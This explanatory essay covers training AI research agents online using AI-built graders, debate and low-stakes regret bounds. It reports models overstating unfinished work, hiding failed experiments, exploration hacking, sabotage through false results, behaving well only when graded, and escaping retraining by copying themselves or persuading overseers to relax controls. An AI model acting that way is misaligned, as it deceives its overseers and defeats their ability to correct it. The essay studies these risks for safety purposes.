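# Grading AI systems' real work with other AI systems, so that they can be trained on it

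## What the proposal is and what problem it answers

Developers train AI models mostly on tasks that a computer can mark, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that passes or fails its tests. People also use these models for work that can't be marked this way, such as a market analysis, a legal memo or a piece of scientific research. One proposal is to have other AI systems grade this work. Several models would read a piece of real work, check its parts and arrive at a score, and the developer would keep training the model that did the work on such scores while it stays in use. The proposal comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and the application its proponents discuss most is alignment research, much of which they hope to hand over to AI.

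### How a score changes a model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each possible next token is. Early training sets the weights by having the model predict a vast body of existing text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to increase the reward.

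In the form now common for language models, the training program sets a task and collects several attempts at it, which differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A grader, meaning whatever turns a piece of work into a score, marks each attempt. If four attempts earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so the best attempt is 0.3 above it and the worst is 0.3 below. The program adjusts the weights slightly to make the text of the best attempt more probable and that of the worst less probable. The two attempts that scored 0.5 have no effect. If attempt yᵢ at task x earns the score rᵢ and the average is r̄, the change to the weights in the simplest version is proportional to Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(yᵢ | x), where ∇ log p(yᵢ | x) is the direction in weight space that makes attempt yᵢ more likely. The program repeats this for many thousands of tasks. Technical papers call the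 model whose weights change "the policy", but "the trained model" is plainer.

This calculation uses only the differences between attempts' scores, so the model learns nothing from four reports of unequal quality if the grader gives them all the same mark. The purpose of the task affects training only through the score. An attempt that earned 0.8 because the grader overlooked a mistake changes the weights exactly as much as one that deserved 0.8. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a division of labour in which the reward defines what the model should achieve and reinforcement learning is used to work out how.

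### A thousand reports a week

A laboratory might run many copies of a research agent, a language model that can run programs, search the literature and work for long stretches without supervision. Together, the copies might deliver 1,000 reports a week, each from a two-day project. In a typical project, an agent might test whether removing a certain kind of document from a model's training data makes the model less likely to flatter its users. Its report would describe the experiments, give the numbers and draw a conclusion.

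The agent is hypothetical, but similar agents already exist. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that propose ideas, run experiments and iterate on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers. It helped that progress on this problem can be measured with a number. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, lists the problem among the areas of alignment research where people have made progress measurable, but most of the 1,000 reports would have no such number.

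Some parts of a report are still easy to check. A script can rerun the code, compare the output with the figures in the text and look up whether the cited papers exist. It is harder to judge whether the conclusion follows. The removed documents may also have been the longest ones, in which case length could explain the result. The test for flattery may measure politeness instead, or the agent may have tried nine versions of the experiment and written up the one that worked. It is harder again to judge whether the question was worth asking, since that may depend on what other researchers do with the answer over the following years. If a specialist needs four hours to form a view of one report, the week's 1,000 reports take 4,000 hours, or the full-time work of 100 specialists, who may still disagree with each other.

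The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people judge it, and his categories fit the parts of a report rather well. "Number-go-up" research is judged only by whether a metric improved. In normal science, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts, and Carlsmith thinks humanity's record of telling good work from bad is fairly strong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, neither experiment nor formal proof settles much, so people have to rely on thinking about it, and the record is much weaker. The flattery report's figures belong in the first category and its conclusion in the second, while its choice of question leans towards the third.

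The related terms "crisp" and "fuzzy" go back to a November 2024 post by Leike in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines them as the two ends of a spectrum. Success on a crisp task is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, while a fuzzy task lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree.

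A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet anyone can tell whether it is one. The troublesome cases are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. "Hard-to-check" is a slightly broader term for any task where telling good work from bad is slow, costly or unreliable even for experts. Slowness and unreliability need different solutions. Paying for more reviewing hours does not produce a correct verdict when the reviewers share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would probably have marked down a report that doubted it, and so would a larger panel.

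### Two problems and one remedy

Nobody can score the target task (the work the model will actually do) both well and at scale. So the developer trains the model on a substitute task that is easier to mark, and hopes that the skill and the good conduct carry over. This creates a second problem, the distribution gap, which is the difference between the situations in training and those in use.

Either problem can occur without the other. A laboratory with a superb grader for research reports might train its agent only once, on last year's projects, and the agent might then do badly on this year's. Another laboratory might train on this week's reports, leaving almost no gap between training and current work, but use a poor grader and so teach its agent the wrong thing.

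Observers of current models blame both. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, draws on long experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded. It reports that the models oversold their work, skipped the trickier parts of large projects and presented the whole as finished, mostly on tasks that were hard or that no program could easily check. The post attributes this mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training, which would make it a scoring problem. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* points to the gap instead. It observes that easily scored tasks make good training material, and that models seem to do worse on tasks a human has to grade. Neither post is strong evidence. Redwood's rests largely on one researcher's unusually demanding use and infers the cause from the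 behaviour, while the LessWrong post describes its own observation as anecdotal. But the two explanations are compatible, and both concern work that is hard to check automatically.

Bowkis and colleagues describe two options for when direct human feedback fails. A developer can train the model on easier tasks and rely on generalisation, which means predicting how it will behave on work nobody can evaluate. Or the developer can improve the reward signal on the hard tasks themselves, which is called scalable oversight. A grader made from AI work is a form of scalable oversight, but if it succeeds, it also removes much of the need for generalisation. Once a grader can score the flattery report tolerably well, the laboratory can train on flattery reports directly instead of on easier tasks.

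The agent can also keep training after it is put to work. In one-off training, the developer trains the agent in spring, freezes its weights and deploys it. By autumn the laboratory is studying newer models with newer tools, and the agent's training fits its work less well. In online training, the grader grades a batch of last week's reports, the developer uses the grades to update the weights, and the updated model writes this week's reports. The agent's training is then never much more than a week behind its work. Human specialists could not keep up that pace for 1,000 reports, but a grader built from AI systems perhaps could.

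The grader also needs updating, for a different reason. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a learned grader and trained a fresh agent against it. The grader's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's actual game score fell sharply. Because the grader was frozen, nobody could correct it when the agent found loopholes.

Training on real work also makes a bad grader more harmful, as Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* points out. A model that picks up bad habits from an exercise unlike its daily work may not show them in use. If it picks them up on tasks that closely resemble that work, or are identical to it, it very likely will. For example, an agent that earns high marks for hiding a failed experiment in graded reports will very likely hide failed experiments in ungraded ones. Where the feedback is poor,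 Redwood Research suggests training more on tasks that are further from real use but that people can grade accurately.

### Where the idea comes from

Two papers from 2018 contain most of the proposal's main ideas. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) observes that training needs some kind of signal. An algorithm can supply one for a game of Go, and a human can supply one for driving. But no person can take in enough to judge an agent's decisions when it designs a transit system or sets economic policy, and waiting several years to see how the economy grew would make learning very slow. Developers tend to use a convenient proxy instead, but a system that maximises user-reported satisfaction, for example, may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

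Their alternative was iterated amplification. A human expert answers a hard question by splitting it into pieces and giving them to several copies of the current model. The model then trains on the team's answers, which should be somewhat better than those it gives alone. They tested this on five toy problems, such as finding distances in a small network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. They say the tests provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

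The same year, Leike and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on simpler tasks help a person evaluate the next model's work. They imagined, for example, an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a second agent that reviews it. In 2021 Christiano argued for continual retraining on live decisions, provided that a small number of those decisions can't do great harm. By July 2024, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) was treating "is this good alignment research?" as the question that scalable oversight should answer.

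In January 2026, Leike wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever before, but that Anthropic's scalable oversight research had made almost no progress on hard fuzzy tasks after spending a good part of 2025 on them. The team's best guess was that reasoning didn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which it had trusted labels. Redwood Research discusses online training on a portion of the real tasks that people give to AI systems, and notes that once the systems take over the work entirely, people no longer have the context to evaluate it.

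### Is checking easier than producing?

The scheme depends on a report being easier to judge than to write. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that, for "many tasks", judging a result is easier than producing it, and supported this with an analogy from computer science. Known methods can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike and colleagues made an exception for bare yes-or-no answers, which are about as hard to judge as to produce, though they think judging becomes easier again once the answer has to come with an explanation. A research report is mostly explanation, which supports applying the assumption to it.

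*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) made the fullest case that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers choose sensibly between smartphones they could not build, and a programmer can confirm a bug they would not have found once somebody points to the faulty line. Cryptography supplies counterexamples, since encrypting a message is far easier than breaking the encryption, but Leike claimed that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

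The bug example shows only that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has found it. Nobody can point to a line of code that proves there are no others. In the round-trip example, likewise, a valid trip proves that one exists, but no comparably short proof is known for the claim that none does. Leike acknowledged in the talk that a reviewer with an AI assistant might still not find every problem in a large body of code. So a low score for the flattery report is well supported if it rests on a confirmed error, but a high score means only that the search found nothing, and its worth depends on how good the search was.

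Redwood Research says that in some of the relevant fields, people would need many months or years to check a project that represents years of human work, because the reasoning is messy and a reviewer has to absorb so much context before forming an opinion. Two-day projects are much easier to check. For them, the assumption looks safe for the code, plausible for the conclusion and unsupported for the choice of question. Leike allows that taste in choosing questions could become a bottleneck, but adds that it takes up only a small fraction of researchers' time, and that a laboratory could let its models try many things and filter the findings afterwards.

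Even if checking work is always easier than doing it, a central doubt about the proposal is whether the grader will generalise. A model that trains every week on its own recent reports never has to generalise far beyond familiar work, but its grader does. The grader's builders can compare its scores with trusted verdicts only on reports that have such verdicts, and they need it to grade all the others. If the grader judges experiments reliably when specialists have audited similar designs, but unreliably when the designs are ones they have never seen, each week's training will teach the agent the grader's errors, and these will affect the next thousand reports the agent writes.

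## Deciding which real tasks to train on

A laboratory that wants its research agent to write better reports can train it on writing reports (the target task) or on something easier to grade (a substitute task). For example, it might show the agent the designs of 2,000 finished experiments without their results and ask it to forecast each result. A script can compare the forecasts with what happened, so grading takes little effort and the grades are exact. Forecasting is a good substitute only if learning to do it well also helps the agent draw sounder conclusions from its own experiments, which it may not.

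### Checking a substitute

Bowkis and colleagues discuss a similar pair of tasks. Their target task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and their substitute is to predict the outcomes of existing honesty evaluations. Some transfer seems likely, since an agent that learns to predict how models behave may also learn what drives their behaviour. But it learns only about behaviour in those evaluations. If the evaluations measure a candid tone instead of honesty, the agent will learn to predict which models sound candid.

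Their main objection is that nobody can tell whether the transfer happened. To find out, the laboratory would have to grade the agent's work on the target task, and it chose a substitute task because it couldn't do that. Solving this problem requires either understanding generalisation well enough to predict the transfer without measuring it, or getting better at grading the target task through scalable oversight.

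The objection is strong where even the best available verdict is unreliable, but weaker where good verdicts just take a lot of time. Suppose specialists can judge a report correctly in four hours. The laboratory can't have them judge 1,000 reports a week, but it can have them judge 50 reports before the forecasting course and 50 after. Those 400 hours would reveal any large improvement. Bowkis and colleagues allow for something like this, noting that it may be more efficient to train on a substitute and confirm the transfer with an oversight method than to train directly on the oversight method's scores. The comparison won't help if the specialists all make the same mistake.

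Some people expect reinforcement learning on more kinds of checkable tasks to improve models' work on uncheckable ones too. They point to writing, which models already do well although nobody can define good writing. Bowkis and colleagues think this is a bad precedent because people know good writing when they see it, so developers could train models on human judgements of it without relying on much generalisation. To test substitutes for training on uncheckable tasks, they suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. A laboratory could try several substitutes and use the known answers to see which one most improves the model's work on these problems.

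The argument against training on the target task is that any faults bad grades teach there will very likely reappear in use, as Redwood Research warns. Substitute tasks may also cause harm. Redwood Research worries that even when a training task's grades are perfectly accurate, a model may acquire a lasting preference for whatever regularly accompanied success, such as having many options open. It still lists training on tasks as close as possible to the real ones among the useful approaches, for as long as people have enough context to evaluate them. Training on the real task also makes it less useful to the laboratory as a test, because once the agent has trained on graded reports, a good report is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

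Redwood Research would also like to measure how much the quality of oversight matters by deliberately limiting it. A laboratory could train four copies of its agent with graders who spend five minutes, half an hour, two hours or four hours on each report, and then have specialists spend two days checking a sample of each copy's reports. If the reports become much more honest with each increase in grading time, the agent's honesty probably depends on how closely people can check it, which is a reason to distrust it on work that nobody can check in four hours. If the copies are about equally honest, there is some reason to trust the agent on work that is harder to check. The test is limited to reports that specialists can check in two days, where good work and work that looks good to specialists are nearly the same thing. The two differ more on harder work, where nobody can run the test.

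### How much carries over

The best-known experiments on learning from inadequate supervision are those of Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. First they trained the small model on correct answers. Then they had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could possibly do. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

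PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy with correct answers 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only imitated its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues tried this on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles and on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. Students consistently beat their supervisors. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when an extra term in the training objective encouraged confident predictions. Results on reward modelling were poor, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to build graders, because it is the only one of the three tasks that consists of grading.

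Burns and colleagues think a strong model can outperform its weak supervisor because the weak labels only have to bring out abilities the strong model already has. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified mathematical model, in which training on weak labels draws out features learned in pretraining and leaves what was learned about other tasks intact. If so, weak supervision should work best on skills that are common in the pretraining data. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their results look too favorable, since GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who were good at the tasks they tested. No such text exists for research beyond human ability. They also expect future models to be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's errors, which would make future models more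 likely to copy their supervisors' mistakes.

Later results vary widely. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones, and proposes learning which weak labels to trust. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four of the most promising earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models on a chat dataset. Wen and colleagues' AI agents then recovered 97%, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. So a laboratory can't apply a figure such as "about half" from one task to another.

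Another kind of substitute is easier problems with correct labels. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty as designers of school exams do. They collected thousands of language models' answers to six sets of questions and fitted a difficulty β to each question and an ability θ to each model, so that the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is two units better succeeds 88% of the time. They sorted each set of questions into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group and tested them on the others. Training helped most on the groups closest in difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than it had without training.

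The same study found that people are bad at guessing which questions are easy for a model. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty for the model in one set of mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. A laboratory that picks "easier" tasks by human judgement may therefore pick tasks that aren't easier for its agent.

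Earlier studies disagree about how hard the training tasks should be, as Kordi and colleagues point out. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy problems did almost as well on hard problems as models trained on hard ones, while Pikus and colleagues found in 2025 that training on the hardest examples worked best. Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that a model fine-tuned on easy problems may not solve hard ones, but that a reward model trained on easy problems can grade answers to hard ones. If that holds up, it favours training the grader on easy cases and using its scores to train the agent on hard ones.

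The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on example answers, without reinforcement learning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares several methods and finds that after training on easy problems, every method except plain fine-tuning improves results on harder ones, and reinforcement learning does best. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative until the researchers trained in two stages designed to help models transfer between forms. In the forecasting course, moving from forecasts to written conclusions therefore looks harder than moving from a simple experiment to a complicated one, because it changes the form of the task rather than its difficulty.

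Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closest to a direct comparison of substitute and target training. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, varying the kind of prompt and the kind of grader. One kind of grader checked only whether the final answer was right. The other was a reward model, which scored the whole response without access to a correct answer. They then tested the copies on mathematics problems and open-ended requests. In the table, MATH500 is the percentage of problems solved, and AlpacaEval is the percentage of requests on which an AI judge preferred the copy's response to a reference response, adjusted for length.

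| Training prompts | Grader | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

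Checkable mathematics is a mediocre substitute for chat requests when the goal is to improve open-ended conversation. Training on it raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, 45% of the 56.9-point gain from training on chat requests. Using more checkable questions didn't help, as an existing model of the same size trained on 46 times as many scored 30.3. Chat training was a much better substitute for mathematics training, producing 93% of its gain in mathematics. Changing the grader made little difference on mathematics prompts, where there is little to judge apart from the answer, and more difference on questions where responses could vary in quality.

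This supports training on target tasks with an imperfect grader, but only for tasks like chat, which is fuzzy but fairly easy for people to judge. Each exchange was also a single turn. An AI judge scored the open-ended tests, and it may favor some of the same qualities as the reward model. Yin and colleagues did check that length and formatting alone did not explain the advantage. On a second benchmark that discounts both, chat training still led mathematics training by 77.0 to 62.8. The mixed run kept the mathematics gains and most of the open-ended ones. It may be the most useful result for a laboratory unsure whether to train on reports or forecasts, since the laboratory can train on both.

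### When mistakes are affordable

An agent's mistakes on live work have consequences while it is still learning, whereas a mistake on an exercise only earns a low grade. Christiano's low-stakes condition describes when a developer can accept this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) bases its safety argument on that condition.

Suppose a model makes T decisions, one after another. ρ is the most that any single decision can matter, meaning the largest difference in value between two things the model could do at that point if it behaved well ever after. k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, so a model making its 500th decision has learned from everything up to decision 500 − k. The standard of comparison is an aligned model that is otherwise just as capable. The goal is for the total loss, compared with that model, to stay within

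O(ρk√T).

When an unfamiliar kind of work arrives, the model may do it badly for a while. It can learn from the first grades after about k decisions, and each mistake before then adds at most ρ to the total loss. The total can keep growing as more unfamiliar work arrives, but more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision falls. Nobody has to foresee the difficult cases, because the model trains on whichever ones come up.

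With ρ = 10, k = 100 and T = 10,000, the bound on the total loss is 10 × 100 × √10,000 = 100,000, or an average of 10 per decision. That average equals ρ, the most that any one decision can lose, so the bound guarantees nothing after 10,000 decisions. With T = 1,000,000, the total is 1,000,000, or 1 per decision. In general, the average is ρk/√T, which is below ρ only when T is greater than k². If the delay doubles, it takes four times as many decisions to get the same guarantee.

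The simplest way to apply this to the research agent is to treat each week's 1,000 reports as one large decision. If the laboratory retrains every week, k is 1, and after a year the average loss is at most 1/√52, or 14%, of the worst possible. If the laboratory had to wait two years to see which reports had been worth writing, k would be 104, and the bound would guarantee nothing for the first 10,816 weeks, or more than 200 years.

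These figures are only illustrations. The O in the formula hides a constant, so the real limit could be several times larger. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this type only for convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, and Christiano had only informal reasons to expect them to behave similarly.

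The formula also assumes that the reward is correct. For a flawed reward, Buhl and colleagues give a version with a second term, O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the fraction of cases in which the model is still wrong after learning to do as well as it can under its grader. The second term grows in proportion to T, so it adds the same amount to the average loss per decision however large T gets. With ε′ = 1% and ρ = 10, that amount is 0.1. Over a million decisions, slow learning adds 1 to the average, ten times as much. Over 100 million, the two are equal, and beyond that most of the average loss comes from the grader. Retraining more often reduces only the first term.

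A poor grader can be unsafe even when each task has low stakes. Christiano warned that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand small pieces, none of which people understand. For example, 1,000 slightly misleading reports might each be harmless but could together lead a laboratory to the wrong conclusion about its next model.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an agent much like the one in the running example. An AI company gives the agent research tasks that would take a person five to 15 days. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, typically for 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main fear is that the agent will commit sabotage, for example by returning false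 results. The company trains it by debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a judge's verdict determines their rewards. The safety case depends on four claims.

The first is that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, meaning that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing how it plays. A levelling-off of the reward would be some evidence for this, but the reward can also level off too early, because reinforcement learning only strengthens behaviour that the model tries. Suppose a debater can identify a flaw in its opponent's argument, and pointing it out would get a reward of 0.9. If it keeps quiet in every attempt and gets 0.5 each time, training has no reason to favour one attempt over another. The reward stays flat, as it would if the debater had nothing left to learn. Exploration hacking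 is when a model does this on purpose, to keep some behaviour from being reinforced.

For this reason the safety case needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust one. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and continue to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence it wasn't holding back. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model and use the best answer's score as the minimum that the trained model should be able to reach. They like exploration guarantees because whether the model is missing reward is a clearer question than whether it is scheming.

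A critic who commented on UK AISI's forum version thinks that this moves most of the difficulty instead of reducing it. Suppose a model knows a password that people could verify but would never guess. A complete guarantee would have to ensure that training gets the model to reveal the password. That is nearly the same as ensuring that the model will share anything it knows, which is most of the alignment problem. The critic adds that debaters will probably keep improving with more training, so there may be no clear point when they have learned the game. But the critic thinks it is very feasible to handle some cases at some levels of capability, and that may be all an early research agent needs.

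The honesty claim, where honesty means giving correct answers, is that a model which plays the debate game well is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Since nobody can check the answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a procedure that would consult a judge on every argument and counterargument, which would take far too much work to run. They have to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly correct. Judges' random errors should average out during training, but shared biases won't. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to ensure. They also doubt that research taste can always be defended by step-by-step argument, so the choice of question is a problem for debate too.

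Online training supports the claim that the agent stays honest once it is in use. Every answer and action goes through debate, and the company retrains the agent every k steps with the same reward as before. The error rate may then drift above ε′, but not past a slightly higher limit, ε. The company uses the finished paper only if it passes several separate debates. If this works, the agent is under the same pressure to be truthful in use as in training.

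Finally, the setting has to tolerate the errors that remain. Buhl and colleagues treat these errors as if a skilled adversary had chosen each one, but argue that successful sabotage would still take some minimum number of bad actions, Z. Suppose a run has 2,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, so that the average run contains two bad actions. If Z is ten and errors occur independently, about one run in 20,000 will contain enough bad actions for sabotage to succeed.

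However, errors may not occur independently. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes 200 bad actions in the hundredth has the same average error rate as one that takes two bad actions in every run. Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre so that runs can't build on one another, and they require that runs don't coordinate. But errors can still bunch in a single run if each run independently has a one-in-a-hundred chance of going bad. The claim therefore needs a limit on errors within a single run, which is harder to establish than an average. In the discussion of the UK AISI version, one author agreed that this claim is the weakest part of the sketch, partly because the agent might talk people into relaxing the arrangements or interfere with its own retraining. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong alignment argument along these lines with current techniques.

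### Acts that nobody can undo

If a single act can cause an unacceptable outcome, then Z is 1, and an error rate of 0.1% means about two potentially disastrous errors in every run of 2,000 actions. The regret bound doesn't help either. If everything the laboratory cares about is worth 1,000,000 and one decision could destroy all of it, then ρ is 1,000,000, and the total loss that the bound allows is always at least that much. Online training corrects the model only after it has made a mistake, which would be too late here.

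Rare failures cause trouble for a similar reason. If an agent produces 1,000 reports a week and does something terrible in one out of 100,000, a grader grading every report will see an example about once every two years. If it grades only 5% of them, it will see one about every 38 years.

The argument also doesn't cover a model that behaves well only when it is being graded. Its graded work is good, so training won't correct its ungraded work, however bad that is. Buhl and colleagues avoid this problem in their low-stakes setting by grading everything. A laboratory that can grade only a sample could choose the reports at random after the agent hands them in, so that nothing in the task reveals which ones will be graded. But an agent with a chance to copy itself out of the datacentre can still work out that a low grade won't matter, because by the time it gets one, nobody will be able to retrain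 it.

Carlsmith describes the general problem as "generalization without room for mistakes". Some situations are safe to test because the worst available action does little harm, while in others a bad action would be a catastrophe. The developer has to use the safe situations to make the model behave well in the dangerous ones, without being able to try again after a failure. This may still be possible. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend wouldn't commit murder given the chance, even though the friend has never had one, and the moon landing succeeded without a rehearsal on the moon. The model also only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

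Carlsmith argues that this is hard for AI because other problems add to it. People may misjudge the model's behaviour even in safe situations, or see that it is bad and be unable to fix it. They cannot get some kinds of test data, such as data on how the model will behave once it is much more intelligent. The model may be working against the tests, and nobody can reliably read its internal reasoning. A better grader would help people judge the model's behaviour and perhaps correct it, but would help much less with the other problems. Carlsmith also notes that fewer situations are safe as models improve, because a sufficiently persuasive or skilled model may find a dangerous option in a situation that used to be harmless.

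As a partial remedy, Buhl and colleagues suggest grading actions before they take effect. The agent would propose several actions, each would be assessed through debate, and only an action that passed would go ahead. This would prevent some of the errors that the grader can recognise, but not actions that it wrongly approves.

### Sorting the tasks

These arguments suggest that the laboratory should consider a task's stakes first, because neither a good grader nor fast retraining makes up for stakes that are too high. If a few bad outputs could do damage that nobody can repair before the next round of training, the laboratory should not use the task for online training. The agent can practise on copies of the system where its actions have no real effect, but doing well there is not enough to let it act alone. A person or an independent safeguard should still approve each real action.

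For tasks that pass, the next thing to check is how long a usable verdict takes to arrive. This delay, counted in training rounds, should be well below the square root of the number of rounds the laboratory expects to run. A year of weekly training has 52 rounds, and the square root of 52 is about seven, so a delay of one or two weeks is suitable but two months is too long.

To decide whether to train on the real work or a substitute, the laboratory compares the grader's verdicts with trusted ones on a sample of the real work. If they agree well, it trains on the real work. If they don't, it trains on the closest task that the grader can mark accurately, preferably an easier task of the same form, and uses the trusted verdicts to check whether the real work improves. If the trusted verdicts are themselves doubtful, the laboratory can't train on the task or validate a substitute for it, and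 people should treat the agent's work on it as suggestions.

The research agent's work rerunning code and reporting figures accurately meets all the criteria, so the laboratory can train on it straight away. Drawing conclusions meets the stakes criterion as long as people read a report before acting on it, and the delay criterion if specialists return their sample within a week or two. Whether to train on it depends on how well the grader's judgments match those of the specialists. Until the laboratory knows that, short reports on simple experiments with known flaws are a better substitute than forecasts. Choosing research questions fails the delay criterion and probably the checkability criterion. Changing the code that trains the laboratory's next model fails the stakes criterion, even though it may be the easiest of these tasks to test.

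## Building a grader from AI work

A script can check most of the figures in the flattery report, but judging whether the conclusion follows requires a grader that can read the report. The simplest such grader is a single language model. A laboratory can add parts to catch what the model misses, though this usually makes grading more expensive.

### Asking one model for a score

The model receives the project's instructions and the report, and returns a score out of 100. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that one piece of AI feedback costs less than a cent, while a human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more. Having a model read a long report costs more than a cent, but still far less than having a specialist read it. The model usually detects when a report is incoherent or ignores the question. It is much less likely to detect that a plausible report is wrong, because it has only the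 report's account of what happened.

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that AI judgements have much less noise than human judgements but much more bias. AI judges' scores do still vary. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had judge models score the same answers ten times. One judge's scores for the same answer had an average standard deviation of 4.3 to 5.4 points on a 100-point scale, depending on what it was judging.

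If one grading of the flattery report has a standard deviation of 4.5 points and gradings are independent, the mean of k gradings has a standard deviation of 4.5/√k. For six gradings, that is about 1.8 points. Halving that would take 24 gradings.

Averaging does nothing about a bias that all six gradings share. If the model gives long reports 6 points too many, the mean is also 6 points too high, and the close agreement between the six scores makes it look more trustworthy than it is. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses a formula that covers both cases. If each of k graders has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two graders' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean error is

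σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

When ρ is 0, this equals σ²/k, the same as for independent gradings. When ρ is 1, extra graders make no difference. When ρ is 0.5, six graders reduce a standard deviation of 4.5 to 3.4, and no number of graders can reduce it below 3.2. In one of Arbuzov's examples, 12 evaluators were trained so similarly that their biases have a correlation of 0.9, and together they remove about as much bias as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

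Using different models as judges helps only as far as their biases differ. In *MÖVE*, scores from three different judges had a standard deviation of 10 to 22 points, two to four times that of one judge's repeated scores. Six gradings from several models should therefore remove more error than six from one model. But models that agree may all be wrong in the same way. The statistical model in *CyclicJudge* (2026) measures each judge's bias relative to the panel's average, so it can't detect a bias that the whole panel shares. Detecting a shared bias requires a trusted verdict from outside the panel.

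The weight update depends only on differences between scores, so a grader that gives every report 6 points too many does no harm in training. But one that gives 6 extra points to longer reports trains the agent to write longer reports. Noise mostly slows learning, because it favours no particular behaviour over thousands of updates. So if the laboratory can afford six gradings of every report, it may do better to spend the money on one grading with less bias.

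### Comparing two reports

A model may find it easier to tell which of two reports is better than to put a number on either. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, have a judge compare every pair of attempts at the same task. The reward for attempt i is the share of the other attempts that it beats:

Rᵢ = (number of wins for attempt i) / (G − 1),

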